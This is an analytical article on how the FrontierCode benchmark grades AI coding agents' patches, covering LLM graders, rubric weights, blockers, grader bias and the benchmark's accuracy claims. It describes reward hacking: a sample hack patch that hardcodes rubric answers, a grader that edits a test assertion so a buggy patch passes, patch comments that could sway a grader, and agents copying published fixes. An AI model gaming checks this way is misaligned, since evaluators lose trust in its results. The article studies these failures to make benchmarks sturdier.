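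All four review tools that Zhang and colleagues tested did better on tests that run the code than on tests that inspect the source. Claude Code passed 38% of the tests that run the code and 31% of those that inspect the source, while OpenAI's Codex passed 38% and 16%. The tools commented less often than people on design and maintainability, which could explain the difference. Source tests that accept only the reviewer's preferred fix could also explain some of it. The human reviewers' score of 100% doesn't help decide between these explanations, because the last stage had already removed every test that an agent could not pass with the human comment.

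To check the tests' quality, two of the researchers independently judged whether each of 50 tests captured the original comment. They agreed on 84% of them, including any tests that both judged to be bad. Zhang and colleagues attribute the disagreements to tests that covered only part of a comment or fitted one implementation too closely. The judges did not have to decide whether the comment itself was correct. If a reviewer was wrong and the contributor complied anyway, the mistake could still become a test.

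## What is left to a language model and what to a human author

FrontierCode uses a language model to judge many objections about how code is written. Lu and colleagues use deterministic tests for anything a program can check, and an LLM grader for "soft qualities", such as whether code is idiomatic, readable and consistent with the project's preferred architecture.

Under this rule, a program would check five of the seven criteria in the invented rubric for the duration library: the values the parser returns, the existing tests, the linter, the new test and the list of changed files. Either a program or a model could check whether the parser reuses the existing function for stripping spaces, since a test can record whether the parser calls it and a model can read the patch. A model is better suited to the last criterion, that the function's description mentions spaces, because a text search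 for "space" would also accept a description saying that the function rejects spaces.

FrontierCode relies on models more than this example suggests. On Hacker News in June 2026, swyx, an outside contributor to the benchmark, estimated that LLMs grade about 60% of its roughly 3,000 criteria. Over 150 tasks, that averages about 20 criteria per task, with about 12 graded by a model. swyx added that a maintainer had validated every criterion.

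This rough figure comes from a forum reply and counts criteria without weighting them. If most blockers are deterministic, programs largely determine whether a patch passes, and the model largely determines how far its score rises above the minimum. But in the jsonschema task, Claude Opus 4.8 failed a blocker on the idiomatic use of `LOG_WARNING()`, which Cognition's rule leaves to a model. Some patches therefore probably score zero because of a model's judgement.

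### Scoring a patch against a written criterion

In the simplest use, the model receives the agent's patch and a criterion in ordinary language, and returns a score. The patch meets the criterion if the score reaches a threshold. Lu and colleagues do not give the scale or the thresholds, but suppose that scores run from 0 to 10 and the threshold is 7. The duration library's maintainer could word the criterion about duplicate code in two ways:

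- The patch makes good use of the library's existing code.
- The patch removes spaces by calling `strip_spaces` and contains no other code for removing them.

With the first wording, the model gives an opinion, so a patch that calls `strip_spaces` but copies three lines from somewhere else might get a 6 in one run and an 8 in the next. The second wording has a yes-or-no answer, so the threshold hardly matters. It also includes a fact that the grader may lack. A patch contains only the changed lines and a few lines around them, so a model that reads only the patch cannot determine that `strip_spaces` exists in another file.

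Willison (2024) passes on similar advice from Hamel Husain, who writes about evaluating AI products. Husain warns against scores from 1 to 5 and recommends that an expert give a yes-or-no verdict with a written explanation.

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Scale AI benchmark of 284 tasks, 70 of them refactors, that uses the yes-or-no approach. For each criterion, the LLM grader answers YES or NO and gives a reason. If a criterion has several parts and the patch misses one, the answer must be NO. The grader is also instructed not to consider whether the required behaviour is desirable. Human experts have already decided that, and the model only has to determine whether the patch complies.

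The refactoring results show why tests alone are not enough for such tasks. Every model would have passed 60% to 80% of the refactors if only the tests had counted, but pass rates on the compulsory criteria were about 15 to 40 points lower. Models often left the restructuring half done, or failed to remove old definitions and helper functions. Not all of these checks needed a language model, since the same group of criteria covers unused imports, which an ordinary linter can find.

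### Judging where a change belongs

A file rule can require that only `parser.py` changes, but not that the changes stay inside `parse_duration`. FrontierCode's semantic scope check uses a model to judge the location or nature of a change within a file.

In the simplest case, a program could split the file into functions and check that only one of them differs. But it would reject a patch that adds a necessary import at the top of the file, so it would need a separate rule for each harmless kind of edit. A model can allow the import and can also apply a criterion such as "Outside `parse_duration`, the patch only updates calls to it."

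The price is that two gradings may disagree over what counts as harmless, which matters most when the scope criterion is a blocker.

### Changing the test to fit the answer

The third use of the model, which Lu and colleagues call adaptive classical grading, is to edit the maintainer's tests or the agent's code so that the two are compatible. The tests then run as usual, and the model does not judge the patch. Cognition built a tool called mutagent to make the edits.

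Suppose the duration library's maintainer asks for the reverse conversion, from seconds to text, so that 5400 becomes `"1h 30m"`. The prompt does not name the new function. The maintainer's test uses the name from the reference solution:

```python
from durations import format_duration

def test_format():
    assert format_duration(5400) == "1h 30m"
```

An agent writes a correct function but calls it `duration_to_text`. The test stops at the import, as in the pylint task. SWE-bench Pro would have put the name in the prompt, but a tool like mutagent can edit the first line of the test instead:

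```python
from durations import duration_to_text as format_duration
```

The assertion stays the same, so the function still has to return the right text.

Now suppose that another agent also writes `duration_to_text`, but its function expects minutes. With the import repaired, the test fails, because 5400 minutes is 90 hours. A model with instructions to align the test with the agent's code might then edit the assertion as well:

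```python
assert format_duration(5400 // 60) == "1h 30m"
```

The test now passes, but the model has treated a bug as a harmless difference in the interface. The rest of the library works in seconds, so a program that converts `"1h 30m"` to a number and back will get `"90h"`.

Forbidding changes to the assertion would prevent this mistake, but the test would then reject a third agent's function, which is correct but requires the caller to name the argument, as in `duration_to_text(seconds=5400)`.

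| Agent's function | Original test | Tool may edit the import | Tool may also edit the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with another name | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Correct, but requires `seconds=` | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Expects minutes | Fails | Fails | Passes |

Neither rule gets all three right. The test's author could get them right by specifying what every edit must preserve, here that the function receives the number 5400 and returns `"1h 30m"`. This requirement would permit `seconds=` and rule out the division by 60.

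Lu and colleagues describe mutagent's edits as surgical but do not say how those edits are limited. They call the tests that follow deterministic, which is true of the test run, but the whole check may not be. If a model edits the tests afresh for each grading, the same patch may be graded against different tests. Saving the edited tests with the result would at least let a person see what the model had changed.

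### Agreement with human graders

Raghavendra and colleagues compared three LLM graders with humans on 200 verdicts about work by Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the matches that two graders would produce by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Opus 4.5 scored 0.88, GPT-5 0.84 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.78. If about half of the verdicts were YES, chance agreement would be 50%, and the three models would have agreed with the humans on about 94%, 92% and 89% of the verdicts. The top two differ by about four verdicts in 200, too few to show that one is the better grader.

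A 6% error rate per criterion compounds over a FrontierCode task, which has about 12 LLM-graded criteria. If a grader wrongly failed 6% of the criteria that a patch met, a flawless patch would get full marks on all 12 only 48% of the time (0.94¹²). Most of these errors would lower the score by a few points, but if three of the criteria were blockers, 17% of flawless patches would score zero. The true rate of wrongly failed criteria is probably lower than 6%, because some of the disagreements counted in the 6% must be cases where the model was too lenient or the human was wrong.

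Some graders are much stricter than this. *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026) tests whether models can combine conflicting changes that two programmers have made to the same code. Compared with 292 human labels, its LLM grader accepted none of the resolutions that people had found unacceptable, but only 64.6% of those they had found acceptable. A model that resolved 60% of conflicts acceptably would therefore score about 39%, and the paper rightly treats such scores as lower bounds. The scores can still rank models fairly if the grader is equally strict with all of them.

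The same grader accepted four of the five resolutions that failed an automatic parsing check. Five cases are very few, but a parser finds such errors every time and takes almost no compute. This is good evidence for Cognition's rule that a program should check whatever it can.

### Agreement on repetition

LLM graders are now quite consistent when they regrade the same work. Raghavendra and colleagues had Opus 4.5 grade 30 answers five times, and it gave the same verdict every time on 99.2% of 510 criteria. The answers were written explanations of code, not patches. In *Explain Your Code* (2026), a model repeatedly graded students' code from 49 examinations. Its scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.999, so nearly all the variation came from differences between students rather than between gradings.

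Small inconsistencies in a model's grading can still add up. *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a geometry exam in which a model graded 435 scripts four times against 28 yes-or-no criteria. The model gave 94.7% of students the same pass or fail result all four times, but only 49.0% got the same total each time.

FrontierCode's pass rate may be less stable than the exam's, because one changed verdict on a blocker drops a high-scoring patch to zero, whereas a student well above the pass mark can lose a point and still pass. Running each agent five times per task averages out some of this noise.

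A grader can also be consistent but inaccurate if it misreads a criterion the same way every time. Different models agree less with one another than one model does with itself. Across 1,306 verdicts in *SWE Atlas*, the kappa between pairs of graders ranged from 0.74 to 0.84, compared with 0.98 between repeated runs of Opus 4.5. Changing the grading model would therefore affect scores more than rerunning the same one. Raghavendra and colleagues advise developers to keep the grader's version fixed and to compare only scores from the same grader. Lu and colleagues do not name the model that grades FrontierCode.

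### Favouring one's own code

The choice of grader matters even more if the grader prefers code from its own developer's models. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this on 177 programming problems, turning the problems' 5,685 tests into yes-or-no criteria. Twelve models judged whether their own and one another's programs met each criterion. Because the real tests provided the right answers, the researchers could count how often a grader passed code that had failed. They divided a grader's error rate on its own failures by its average error rate on the failures of unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no favouritism.

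| Grader | Correct verdicts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 20.2 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 91% | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 1.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92% | 1.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77% | 1.0 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 65% | 0.8 |

GPT-5 was the most accurate grader and also the most biased. The bias ratio compares how often a grader wrongly passes its own failures with how often it wrongly passes other models' failures, so a grader that makes few errors overall can still have a high ratio. For example, if a grader with a ratio of 20 wrongly passes 1% of other models' failures, it wrongly passes 20% of its own.

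A likely reason is that a model that overlooked an edge case while writing a program will often overlook it again while reading the program. If so, hiding the author's name would help little. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that hiding which model had written a medical answer removed only about 8% of the bias.

The bias can extend to related models. *Play Favorites* (2025), which is not specific to code, found that Claude and GPT graders gave higher scores to other models in their own family, after allowing for answer quality. This is a concern for *SWE Atlas*, which uses Opus 4.5 to grade newer Claude models as well as their competitors. The human comparison does not remove the concern, because the published kappas combine verdicts on Claude's and GPT-5's work.

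However, a model may give its own work high marks because it is a poor judge, not because it favours itself. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), CodeLlama 7B rated the content of its own code summaries 1.14 points above the median of three human ratings. But its ratings hardly varied, so the paper concludes that the model was simply a poor judge of summaries.

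A panel of graders from different developers reduces favouritism, but it requires many more verdicts. When Pombal and colleagues used a majority vote of five models to judge whether simple instructions such as "no commas" had been followed, favouritism fell but did not disappear, and accuracy stayed the same or rose. By swyx's estimate, FrontierCode needs about 1,800 LLM verdicts to grade one attempt at every task. Five attempts would need 9,000, and a panel of five graders would raise that to 45,000 for each model at each reasoning effort.

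Pombal and colleagues also suggest using disagreement between graders to flag criteria that are prone to biased grading. Removing such criteria would make a benchmark more reliable, but in FrontierCode it might also remove many of the matters of taste that Cognition recruited maintainers to judge. It would be better to send a disputed criterion back to its author for rewording.

### Length, presentation and narrow criteria

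The way work is presented also affects LLM graders' verdicts. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) tested LLM graders on generated code, repairs and tests, adding cues to the prompts about such things as an answer's length, its position or the authority behind it. These cues systematically changed the verdicts, even though the graders were often accurate without them. Two small Qwen models showed nearly the same pattern of biases, while the effects on GPT graders were less uniform.

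FrontierCode avoids the position effect because its grader does not choose between two patches. The other cues are harder to exclude, since an agent writes the comments in its own patch. A comment such as "follows the project's standard pattern" might sway a grader that is checking whether the patch follows that pattern. Removing comments before grading would prevent this, but then the grader could not assess the comments themselves. Length is less of a concern where a scope check already limits the size of the patch.

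Narrow criteria help with some of these problems. Pombal and colleagues found much less favouritism when graders applied yes-or-no criteria than when they chose the better of two answers, but the criteria made little difference compared with giving each answer one overall rating. Showing graders one criterion at a time produced slightly more favouritism than showing them all together, perhaps because graders can more easily excuse a failure when they see only one criterion.

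Raghavendra and colleagues credit narrow criteria for the good agreement between their graders. This is plausible, but they report no agreement figures for broad criteria. A narrow criterion also doesn't help if it measures the wrong thing.

### What the maintainer still decides

Models can do much of the drafting. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), developers edited rubrics that a model had written for grading patches. The drafts were typically about 2,000 characters long, and none needed a complete rewrite. The developers mostly deleted text, including the requirement that "changes must be minimal" and demands for dependencies, tests or comments that the fix did not need. These requirements would have made the grader reject valid patches.

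A size limit may still be right for another task, and experts misjudge such requirements too. Scale AI had three experts audit every *SWE Atlas* task and dropped any criterion that at least two of them considered invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive.

Deciding how requirements trade off is harder to hand over to a model. Suppose one agent fixes the duration library's handling of spaces by adding four lines. Another rewrites the code that splits the text, so that it handles every kind of whitespace and two old workarounds become unnecessary. The second patch improves the library more but is more likely to break something. A maintainer about to publish a release may want the first, while one who has been meaning to clean up the parser may want the second. A model can describe both patches accurately, but the code alone does not determine which one the project should prefer. The rubric's author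 records that preference by making a line limit a blocker, making it a minor criterion or leaving it out.

*SWE Atlas* sets some of these choices for all projects. For example, its documentation criteria never affect whether a refactor passes. FrontierCode lets each maintainer choose, which is closer to how projects work but makes the result depend more on the individual maintainer.

A model might learn to predict a maintainer's choices from a project's past reviews, and current models may already do this fairly well. Somebody with authority over the project would still have to confirm the predictions, because FrontierCode's scores are supposed to reflect what that person would merge. They would also have to confirm predictions about alternatives that the reference solution does not anticipate. Whether callers should have to write `seconds=` is a small decision about the library's interface,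 and mutagent should not make it by default.

Sometimes the project's own solution is wrong. During work on FrontierCode 2.0, an agent in one of Cognition's automated audits found a security vulnerability that a project's reviewers had missed in code they had already merged. People reviewed the finding before Cognition reported it to the maintainers. People are needed even when a model is better at finding faults, because somebody has to decide whether the merged code should still be the standard. A grader that takes merged code as its standard cannot do that. The grader for Java merge conflicts, for example, compares each resolution with the developer's own, so if the developer's version contained a vulnerability, the grader might count a safe version as a mistake.

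### One project's standard

A commenter in the Hacker News discussion doubted that anyone could measure code quality in models when people cannot agree on what it is. METR's study showed that people disagree even about patches that a project has already merged. The usual reply is that a benchmark doesn't need universal agreement, because each task tests only for what one project would accept.

Scoring each project by its own rules works well when projects disagree. One project may want a comment on every public function, and another may discourage comments. A human contributor or an agent can satisfy both by reading each project's guidelines and the surrounding code. The average score over 36 projects then measures how well an agent adapts to local rules, and nobody has to decide whose rules are best.

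According to Willison, Husain recommends relying on one expert rather than several, because this keeps the verdicts consistent. That makes sense for a company assessing its own product, since it can choose whose judgement counts. It is a weaker answer to disagreement within an open-source project with several maintainers, where one person's verdicts can be consistent without being representative. The two scikit-learn maintainers in METR's study might each write a clear rubric for the same task and choose different blockers. An LLM grader could apply either rubric accurately, and its high agreement with human graders would not show that the maintainers disagreed.

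Maintainers probably disagree much more about some criteria than others. Two maintainers will rarely differ over whether `"1h 30m 10s"` should return 5410, but they may well differ over whether a redundant comment matters. This does the most harm when only one of them would treat the point as a blocker.

Cognition could measure the effect by asking a second maintainer of the same project to choose blockers and weights independently, then scoring the same patches under both rubrics. Lu and colleagues don't describe such a comparison. If the models ranked in the same order under both rubrics, one maintainer's standard would be good enough for ranking them, but their percentage scores would still depend on which maintainer wrote the rubric.

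## How the criteria are tested before use

Before a FrontierCode task is used, its author tries to break the rubric, scores trial patches with it and takes it through several reviews. Few benchmarks are checked this thoroughly. In *Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility Matter*, Cao, Chan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 572 code benchmarks from 2014 to 2025 and found that 48.1% had no quality check, 43.7% had been checked by hand, and only 1.4% had been checked by running code.

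### Attacking the rubric

The author first writes down the reason for each criterion, which mostly exposes criteria that are too strict. Suppose the duration library's maintainer limits patches to 30 changed lines because long changes to the parser are hard to review. That reason doesn't apply to tests, so the limit shouldn't count lines changed in tests. This step cannot reveal missing criteria, because it only examines those already on the list.

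To find gaps, the author then plays the part of a careless or dishonest programmer and looks for a wrong or unfinished patch that would still pass. Lu and colleagues call this part of the process the hack report. The following patch would beat the invented rubric for the duration library:

```python
def parse_duration(text):
    """Convert a duration, with or without spaces, to seconds."""
    strip_spaces(text)
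    known = {"1h 30m": 5400, "1h 30m 10s": 5410}
    if text in known:
        return known[text]
    ...  # the old code, unchanged
```

The patch returns the right answers for the two strings in the rubric, and it calls the existing function for stripping spaces but discards the result. If the programmer adds a test that `"1h 30m"` returns 5400, the patch gets all 20 points, even though `"2h 15m"` still produces an error. The author could catch this by inserting spaces into a hundred other durations and requiring the parser to return the same answers as it does without the spaces. The criterion about the existing function should also require the parser to use that function's result.

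The second half of the hack report covers false negatives. The author writes a valid solution that differs from the reference solution, and if it fails, the rubric is too rigid. In the duration library, for example, a programmer could make the code that splits the text ignore spaces, so there is no need to strip them. This patch duplicates nothing, but it fails the blocker that requires a call to the existing function. The maintainer then has to decide whether to require that call or only to require that the library has no second function for the same job.

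An author who forgot a case while writing the rubric may well forget it again while trying to hack the rubric, so Cognition also has Devin look for new hacks. An agent can try many more tricks than a person would, and the gaps it finds are probably the ones other agents would exploit. Lu and colleagues mention Devin only in connection with hacks, however, so the author alone may be searching for valid alternatives.

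Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) automated parts of this process in *Veritas*. They generated "near-misses", which a sound grader must reject, by removing one step from a reference solution or slightly changing one value. They also generated "equivalents", which add something harmless to the reference solution and must pass. On 33 of 146 airline and banking tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark for agents that deal with customers, the official grader accepted at least one near-miss, although it rejected an agent that did nothing. On those tasks it caught only 53% of near-misses on average. No grader rejected an equivalent, but that is weak evidence of fairness because the equivalents were so similar to the reference solution.

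Finding a truly different solution takes more judgement. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents* (2026) describes an audit in which Claude and GPT models checked 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks for coding agents. A suspected false negative counted only if the tests, when run, rejected a concrete alternative fix. The models had to judge whether that fix was reasonable, because running the tests can't show this. In FrontierCode the maintainer makes that judgement, which is an advantage when it depends on what the project's maintainers want.

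Reviews can also find faults in the reference solution. According to Cognition, the reference solution differs from the project's own pull request in 60% of the tasks in FrontierCode 1.0 and 80% in 2.0. A difference doesn't necessarily mean the project's code was wrong, since a task based on several pull requests or a free-form request may need a new solution anyway. But Cognition reports that its reviews for 2.0 often found subtle edge cases in the projects' code.

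### Ranking the patches that pass

The author of a pass-or-fail test can check patches one at a time, because each patch is either in the right group or the wrong one. A weighted rubric must also put the acceptable patches in the right order, which requires comparing them with one another. Here are two more patches for the duration library, graded with the invented rubric:

| Criterion | Weight | Patch D | Patch E |
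|---|---|---|---|
| The three blockers | 11 | Pass | Pass |
| The linter reports no errors | 2 | Fail | Pass |
| The patch adds a test that fails on the old code | 3 | Pass | Fail |
| Only the parser and its tests change | 2 | Fail | Pass |
| The function's description mentions spaces | 2 | Fail | Pass |
| Score | 20 | 70% | 85% |

Patch D has a misordered import, corrects a spelling mistake in an unrelated file and leaves the description out of date. The maintainer could fix these in a couple of minutes. Patch E is tidy but has no test, so nothing would catch the bug if it came back. The maintainer asked the original volunteer for such a test and would prefer patch D, but patch E scores higher under the weights.

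Each weight looks sensible on its own, but patch E ranks above patch D because D loses six points for three small faults and E loses only three for its missing test. For patch D to rank first, the test must be worth more than six points. With a weight of seven, patch D scores 75% and patch E 71%. The maintainer could also make the test a blocker, which would reduce patch E's score to zero.

Cognition's calibration step is meant to catch such problems. The author writes four solutions aimed at different scores between 0 and 100%. This would reveal gaps in the scale, such as the one between 0 and 55% in the invented rubric, and expose a rubric that scores a mediocre patch and an excellent one nearly the same.

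The solutions the author writes determine whether this check would catch the mistake with patches D and E. To test the weights, the author needs patches with different strengths, and should rank them before seeing their scores. It is easy to make a perfect patch worse in stages, first breaking the linter, then also removing the test, and so on, but this doesn't test the weights. Each patch meets every criterion the next one meets and at least one more, so any positive weights will put them in the right order.

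Even then, four solutions cover few of the possibilities. The invented rubric has four non-blocking criteria, so a passing patch can meet or miss them in 16 combinations, which form 120 pairs. In 55 of those pairs, each patch meets a criterion that the other misses, so which one scores higher depends on the weights. If one of the author's four solutions scores zero, the other three provide only three pairs.

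Occasional ranking mistakes may cancel out over 150 tasks. But if one model regularly leaves out tests and another regularly breaks linting rules, the same ranking mistake will favour the same model every time and won't cancel out.

Comparing patches can also reveal missing criteria. *DoGBench* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for software documentation, had AI agents compare anonymous patches side by side and look for differences that the draft rubric didn't cover. The agents ignored any difference they judged unimportant to a reader. FrontierCode could do the same with its trial solutions and with real agents' patches.

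### Review by other people

The pod lead and a Cognition researcher review the task after calibration. Either can send it back, and Lu and colleagues report that most tasks go through several revisions. Reviewers can catch vague wording, reasons that don't support their criteria, and weights that seem disproportionate. They are less likely to notice that a rubric rejects an unusual but valid design, because they read the task with the author's solution in front of them.

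For a random subset of tasks, researchers also solve the task to check that the instructions are clear and the grading is fair. This is probably the best check on false negatives, as long as the researchers have not seen the reference solution or the rubric. A researcher who misunderstands the prompt, or solves the problem in an unexpected way, will expose a fault the author could not easily have foreseen.

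Lu and colleagues don't give the size of the subset or the number of faults it revealed. If researchers solved 15 of the 150 tasks and one task in ten was unfair, they would have about a one-in-five chance of encountering no unfair tasks. Testing a small sample can improve the tasks in it but provides little evidence about the rest.

### How small errors add up

A patch has to satisfy every blocker to score anything, so even rare errors matter. Suppose a task has ten blockers, and each wrongly fails a good patch 2% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that a good patch gets through all ten is

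0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

so about 18% of good patches score zero. A model whose patches were all mergeable could pass only 82% of the time, and one whose patches were mergeable half the time would pass about 41%, if no bad patches got through.

| Blockers | Good patches that score zero, at 2% error per blocker | At 0.5% error per blocker |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 5% |
| 14 | 25% | 7% |
| 20 | 33% | 10% |

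FrontierCode 2.0's tasks have 43% more blockers than its predecessor's, equivalent to going from ten per task to about 14. The stricter rubrics will wrongly reject more good patches unless the individual checks became more reliable.

The blockers' errors may not be independent. If all ten wrongly failed the same good patches, for example because they were all written for one design, only 2% of good patches would score zero. If no two wrongly failed the same good patch, the figure would be 20%. Independent errors would give about 18%, which is closer to the worst case.

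False positives behave differently. A patch that violates one of the ten blockers can pass only if that check misses the fault and the other nine work correctly. If checks miss faults 2% of the time, that happens for 1.7% of such patches. Adding blockers therefore makes a rubric better at keeping bad patches out and worse at letting good ones in. (A fault that no criterion covers still gets through, however many blockers there are.)

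An author can't show by hand that a blocker is reliable enough. To be reasonably confident that it wrongly fails no more than 0.5% of good patches, the author would need to see it pass about 600 different good patches without failing any. The hack report requires only one valid alternative. Testing a criterion against that alternative can reveal that the criterion is too rigid, but a criterion that accepts it may still be unsound.

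DoGBench caps the score of a patch with a critical defect at 60 out of 100 instead of reducing it to zero, so a perfect patch loses only 40 points if it is wrongly judged to fail a critical criterion. But a patch that would mislead readers can still score 60. Liu and colleagues set the cap as a policy choice and did not derive it from maintainers' decisions.

### The 81% claim

Cognition's launch post uses the same 81% figure for two different claims about the accuracy of FrontierCode's grading. Lu and colleagues first report an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-bench Pro, and later 81% fewer misclassification errors than "other leading benchmarks", a category that includes false negatives. Scott Wu of Cognition wrote on X of "~80% fewer false positives", which fits the first claim.

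Noqta reports an audit by Datacurve that covered 30 tasks from SWE-bench Pro and 30 from DeepSWE, another recent coding benchmark. A language model judged whether each of 789 attempts at the SWE-bench Pro tasks had implemented the requested behaviour. The benchmark's tests produced 8.5% false positives and 24.0% false negatives when compared with the model's verdicts.

If Cognition had measured the same rates for SWE-bench Pro, an 81% cut in false positives would leave FrontierCode with a false positive rate of 1.6% and an unknown false negative rate. An 81% cut in all misclassifications would leave a total misclassification rate of 6.2%. We could infer something about how often FrontierCode rejects good patches only from the second figure, and such rejections are the greater worry for a benchmark with many blockers.

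Lu and colleagues base the claim on agent trajectories, the records of agents' attempts at tasks. The usual method is to decide independently whether each patch is correct and compare that label with the grader's result. Lu and colleagues chart false positive and false negative rates by benchmark in the post, but they do not say how many trajectories they used, which models produced them, or whether people or a language model labelled them.

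The choice of labeller can change the baseline substantially. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, engineers blamed low-coverage tests, a source of false positives, more than twice as often as the software agents did. The engineers had to assess each task before reading the agents' analysis, and their judgements matched the agents' fault categories in 74% of cases. It is unclear from Cognition's post whether it took similar care.

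A lower false positive rate can also come from harder tasks. Suppose one in five accepted patches is bad on each of two benchmarks. If agents pass 60% of attempts on the first and 12% on the second, false positives make up 12% of all attempts on the first and 2.4% on the second. That is an 80% reduction, even though a pass is no more trustworthy on the second benchmark. It is unclear whether this affected Cognition's figure, because Lu and colleagues don't specify whether they divided the number of false positives by all attempts, by bad patches or by accepted patches.

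The standard used to label the solutions matters even more. Lu and colleagues define a false positive as a wrong solution that the grader rewards, and they mention incomplete test coverage in their explanation. If the labels covered only whether the code worked, the 81% shows that FrontierCode is better at detecting broken code, but it isn't evidence about the criteria for design, scope and style, which are the main reason for involving maintainers. If a false positive instead meant any accepted patch that a maintainer would refuse, SWE-bench Pro would do badly almost by definition, since its tests don't check for quality.

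DeepSWE shows why a benchmark shouldn't be judged by a single error rate. Datacurve's audit found a false positive rate of 0.3% for DeepSWE. Zhang and colleagues removed one block of changes from each reference solution in *Veritas*, and the incomplete patch still got full marks on 36 of 106 DeepSWE tasks. Both results can be right, because the agents in the audit may rarely have left out those blocks, and some of the blocks may have been unimportant. But a later model that makes different mistakes could have many more bad patches accepted, on FrontierCode as well as DeepSWE.

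The published evidence isn't strong enough to support Lu and colleagues' conclusion that FrontierCode's scores are "the most accurate ranking currently available". Outsiders can't repeat the measurement on the private tasks, and Epoch AI's listing isn't an independent check because it uses Cognition's leaderboard data. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard, including those for proprietary benchmarks, to come with an audit trail that covers manual reviews, hidden requirements, leakage and the remaining uncertainty. Cognition could publish the number of trajectories, the labelling instructions and the counts of each kind of error without revealing any task.

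### Asking maintainers who have not seen the rubric

Cognition could test more directly whether a rubric measures mergeability. It could freeze the rubrics, collect patches from models that nobody used while writing the rubrics, and ask other maintainers of the same projects to review them without seeing the rubric, the score or the model's name. It could then count how many passing patches the maintainers rejected and how many failing patches they would have merged.

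METR's second study is a good model, particularly because it mixed human patches with the AI ones. Its maintainers accepted only 68% of patches that their projects had already merged. If reviewers accepted 60% of the patches that passed a FrontierCode rubric, the rubric would look poor against a standard of 100% but respectable against 68%. Having two maintainers review some of the same patches would show how much of the disagreement with the rubric comes from differences between reviewers.

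The same reviewers could test the weights. A maintainer would say which of two patches that pass all the blockers, such as D and E, is better, and Cognition would check whether the scores rank them the same way. Picking the better patch is easier than deciding whether one deserves 70% or 75%, and it directly tests the order that the weights produce.

Cognition has not published a comparison of this kind for FrontierCode. The nearest published example is DoGBench, which grades changes to documentation instead of code. Language models wrote its rubrics. Maintainers of projects such as Helm and PostHog reviewed anonymous patches without seeing the rubrics, and Liu and colleagues then compared the maintainers' criteria with the generated ones.

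On 21 tasks, the generated rubrics covered 89% of what the maintainers had asked for, weighted by importance. The rubrics and the maintainers' own criteria put pairs of patches in the same order 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. In a separate check on 20 tasks, the LLM grader agreed with human verdicts on 310 of 330 criteria, though one of the paper's authors had settled the disagreements among the humans.

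These results are encouraging, especially since models wrote the rubrics. A maintainer who writes a rubric by hand should capture at least as much of what they want. But only one maintainer reviewed each task, so the study cannot show whether a second maintainer would have asked for the same things. It also compares one list of criteria with another rather than with a decision to merge. Liu and colleagues warn that a maintainer might not merge a patch unchanged even if it has no critical defects.

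## Larger tasks, stricter criteria and the scores, July to December 2026

Models did badly on FrontierCode's hardest tasks at first. In June 2026, Lu and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 4.8 led on Diamond, the 50 hardest tasks, with 13.4%. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 4.7%. Newer models have since overtaken these scores, but the June results still show where the difficulty lay. Opus 4.8 scored 34.3% on Main and 51.8% on Extended, while Kimi K2.6, then the best open-source model, scored 3.8%, 16% and 37% on the three sets. Because each set contains the one before it, subtraction gives an approximate score for each third of the benchmark:

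| Tasks | Claude Opus 4.8 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest 50 | 13% | 4% |
| Middle 50 | 55% | 28% |
| Easiest 50 | 87% | 79% |

The two models scored almost the same on the easiest third of the tasks, and most of the gap between them came from the middle third. Lu and colleagues don't explain how they ranked the tasks. If they used the launch models' results, the hardest 50 would include some tasks that those models failed only by chance, and later models would appear slightly better even if they weren't.

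### Version 1.1 and published solutions

Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) announced the company's own coding model on 10 September and gave scores on FrontierCode 1.1, a revised version of the benchmark. According to Epoch AI, this version has only the Main and Extended sets, and a run scores zero if Cognition flags it for unfair use of the internet.

Without such a rule, copying can be common. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain) found that 63% of one leading model's successful runs on SWE-bench Pro had retrieved the published fix instead of working it out.

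Contributors normally look things up, which is a reason for Cognition not to cut off the internet altogether. An agent working on the duration library may reasonably read Python's documentation on text patterns, but it should get no credit for opening the pull request that fixed the bug and copying the answer. The rule allows the first and penalises the second, but somebody has to tell them apart. A missed copy inflates the score, and a mistaken flag gives a good patch a score of zero. Some cases are unclear. For example, the library's current documentation might describe how the function has treated spaces since the fix, so an agent could learn the required behaviour without seeing any of the code.

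Scores on Main rose quickly despite the new rule. Opus 4.8 led in June with 34.3%, and by October Claude Opus 5.5 had scored 54.6% on version 1.1. Kimi K3 scored 44.2%, against 16% for K2.6. The internet rule can only lower a score, so it can't explain the rise, though other changes in the revision might account for part of it. Scores had also moved closer together, with the eight models that Cognition later tested on both 1.1 and 2.0 falling within 11 points of one another on 1.1.

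### Larger changes and thoroughness

Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 on 27 October 2026. It drew tasks from 55% more repositories, which would mean about 56 projects if the comparison is with the original 36, and added security patches and performance improvements to the task set. The reference solutions change 67% more files on average than in version 1.1, in codebases that are 25% larger. The first version relied on its rubrics for difficulty, while 2.0 combines larger patches with 43% more blockers per task.

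Some of the new difficulty comes from what Cognition calls thoroughness criteria, which are conditions for correctness that the prompt doesn't state but that an agent can infer from the instructions and the existing code. They are meant to catch patches that fix the reported case but leave or introduce a serious fault elsewhere. In Cognition's first example, the prompt reports a bug in one code path, and the same bug exists in a sibling path, which is separate code that does a similar job.

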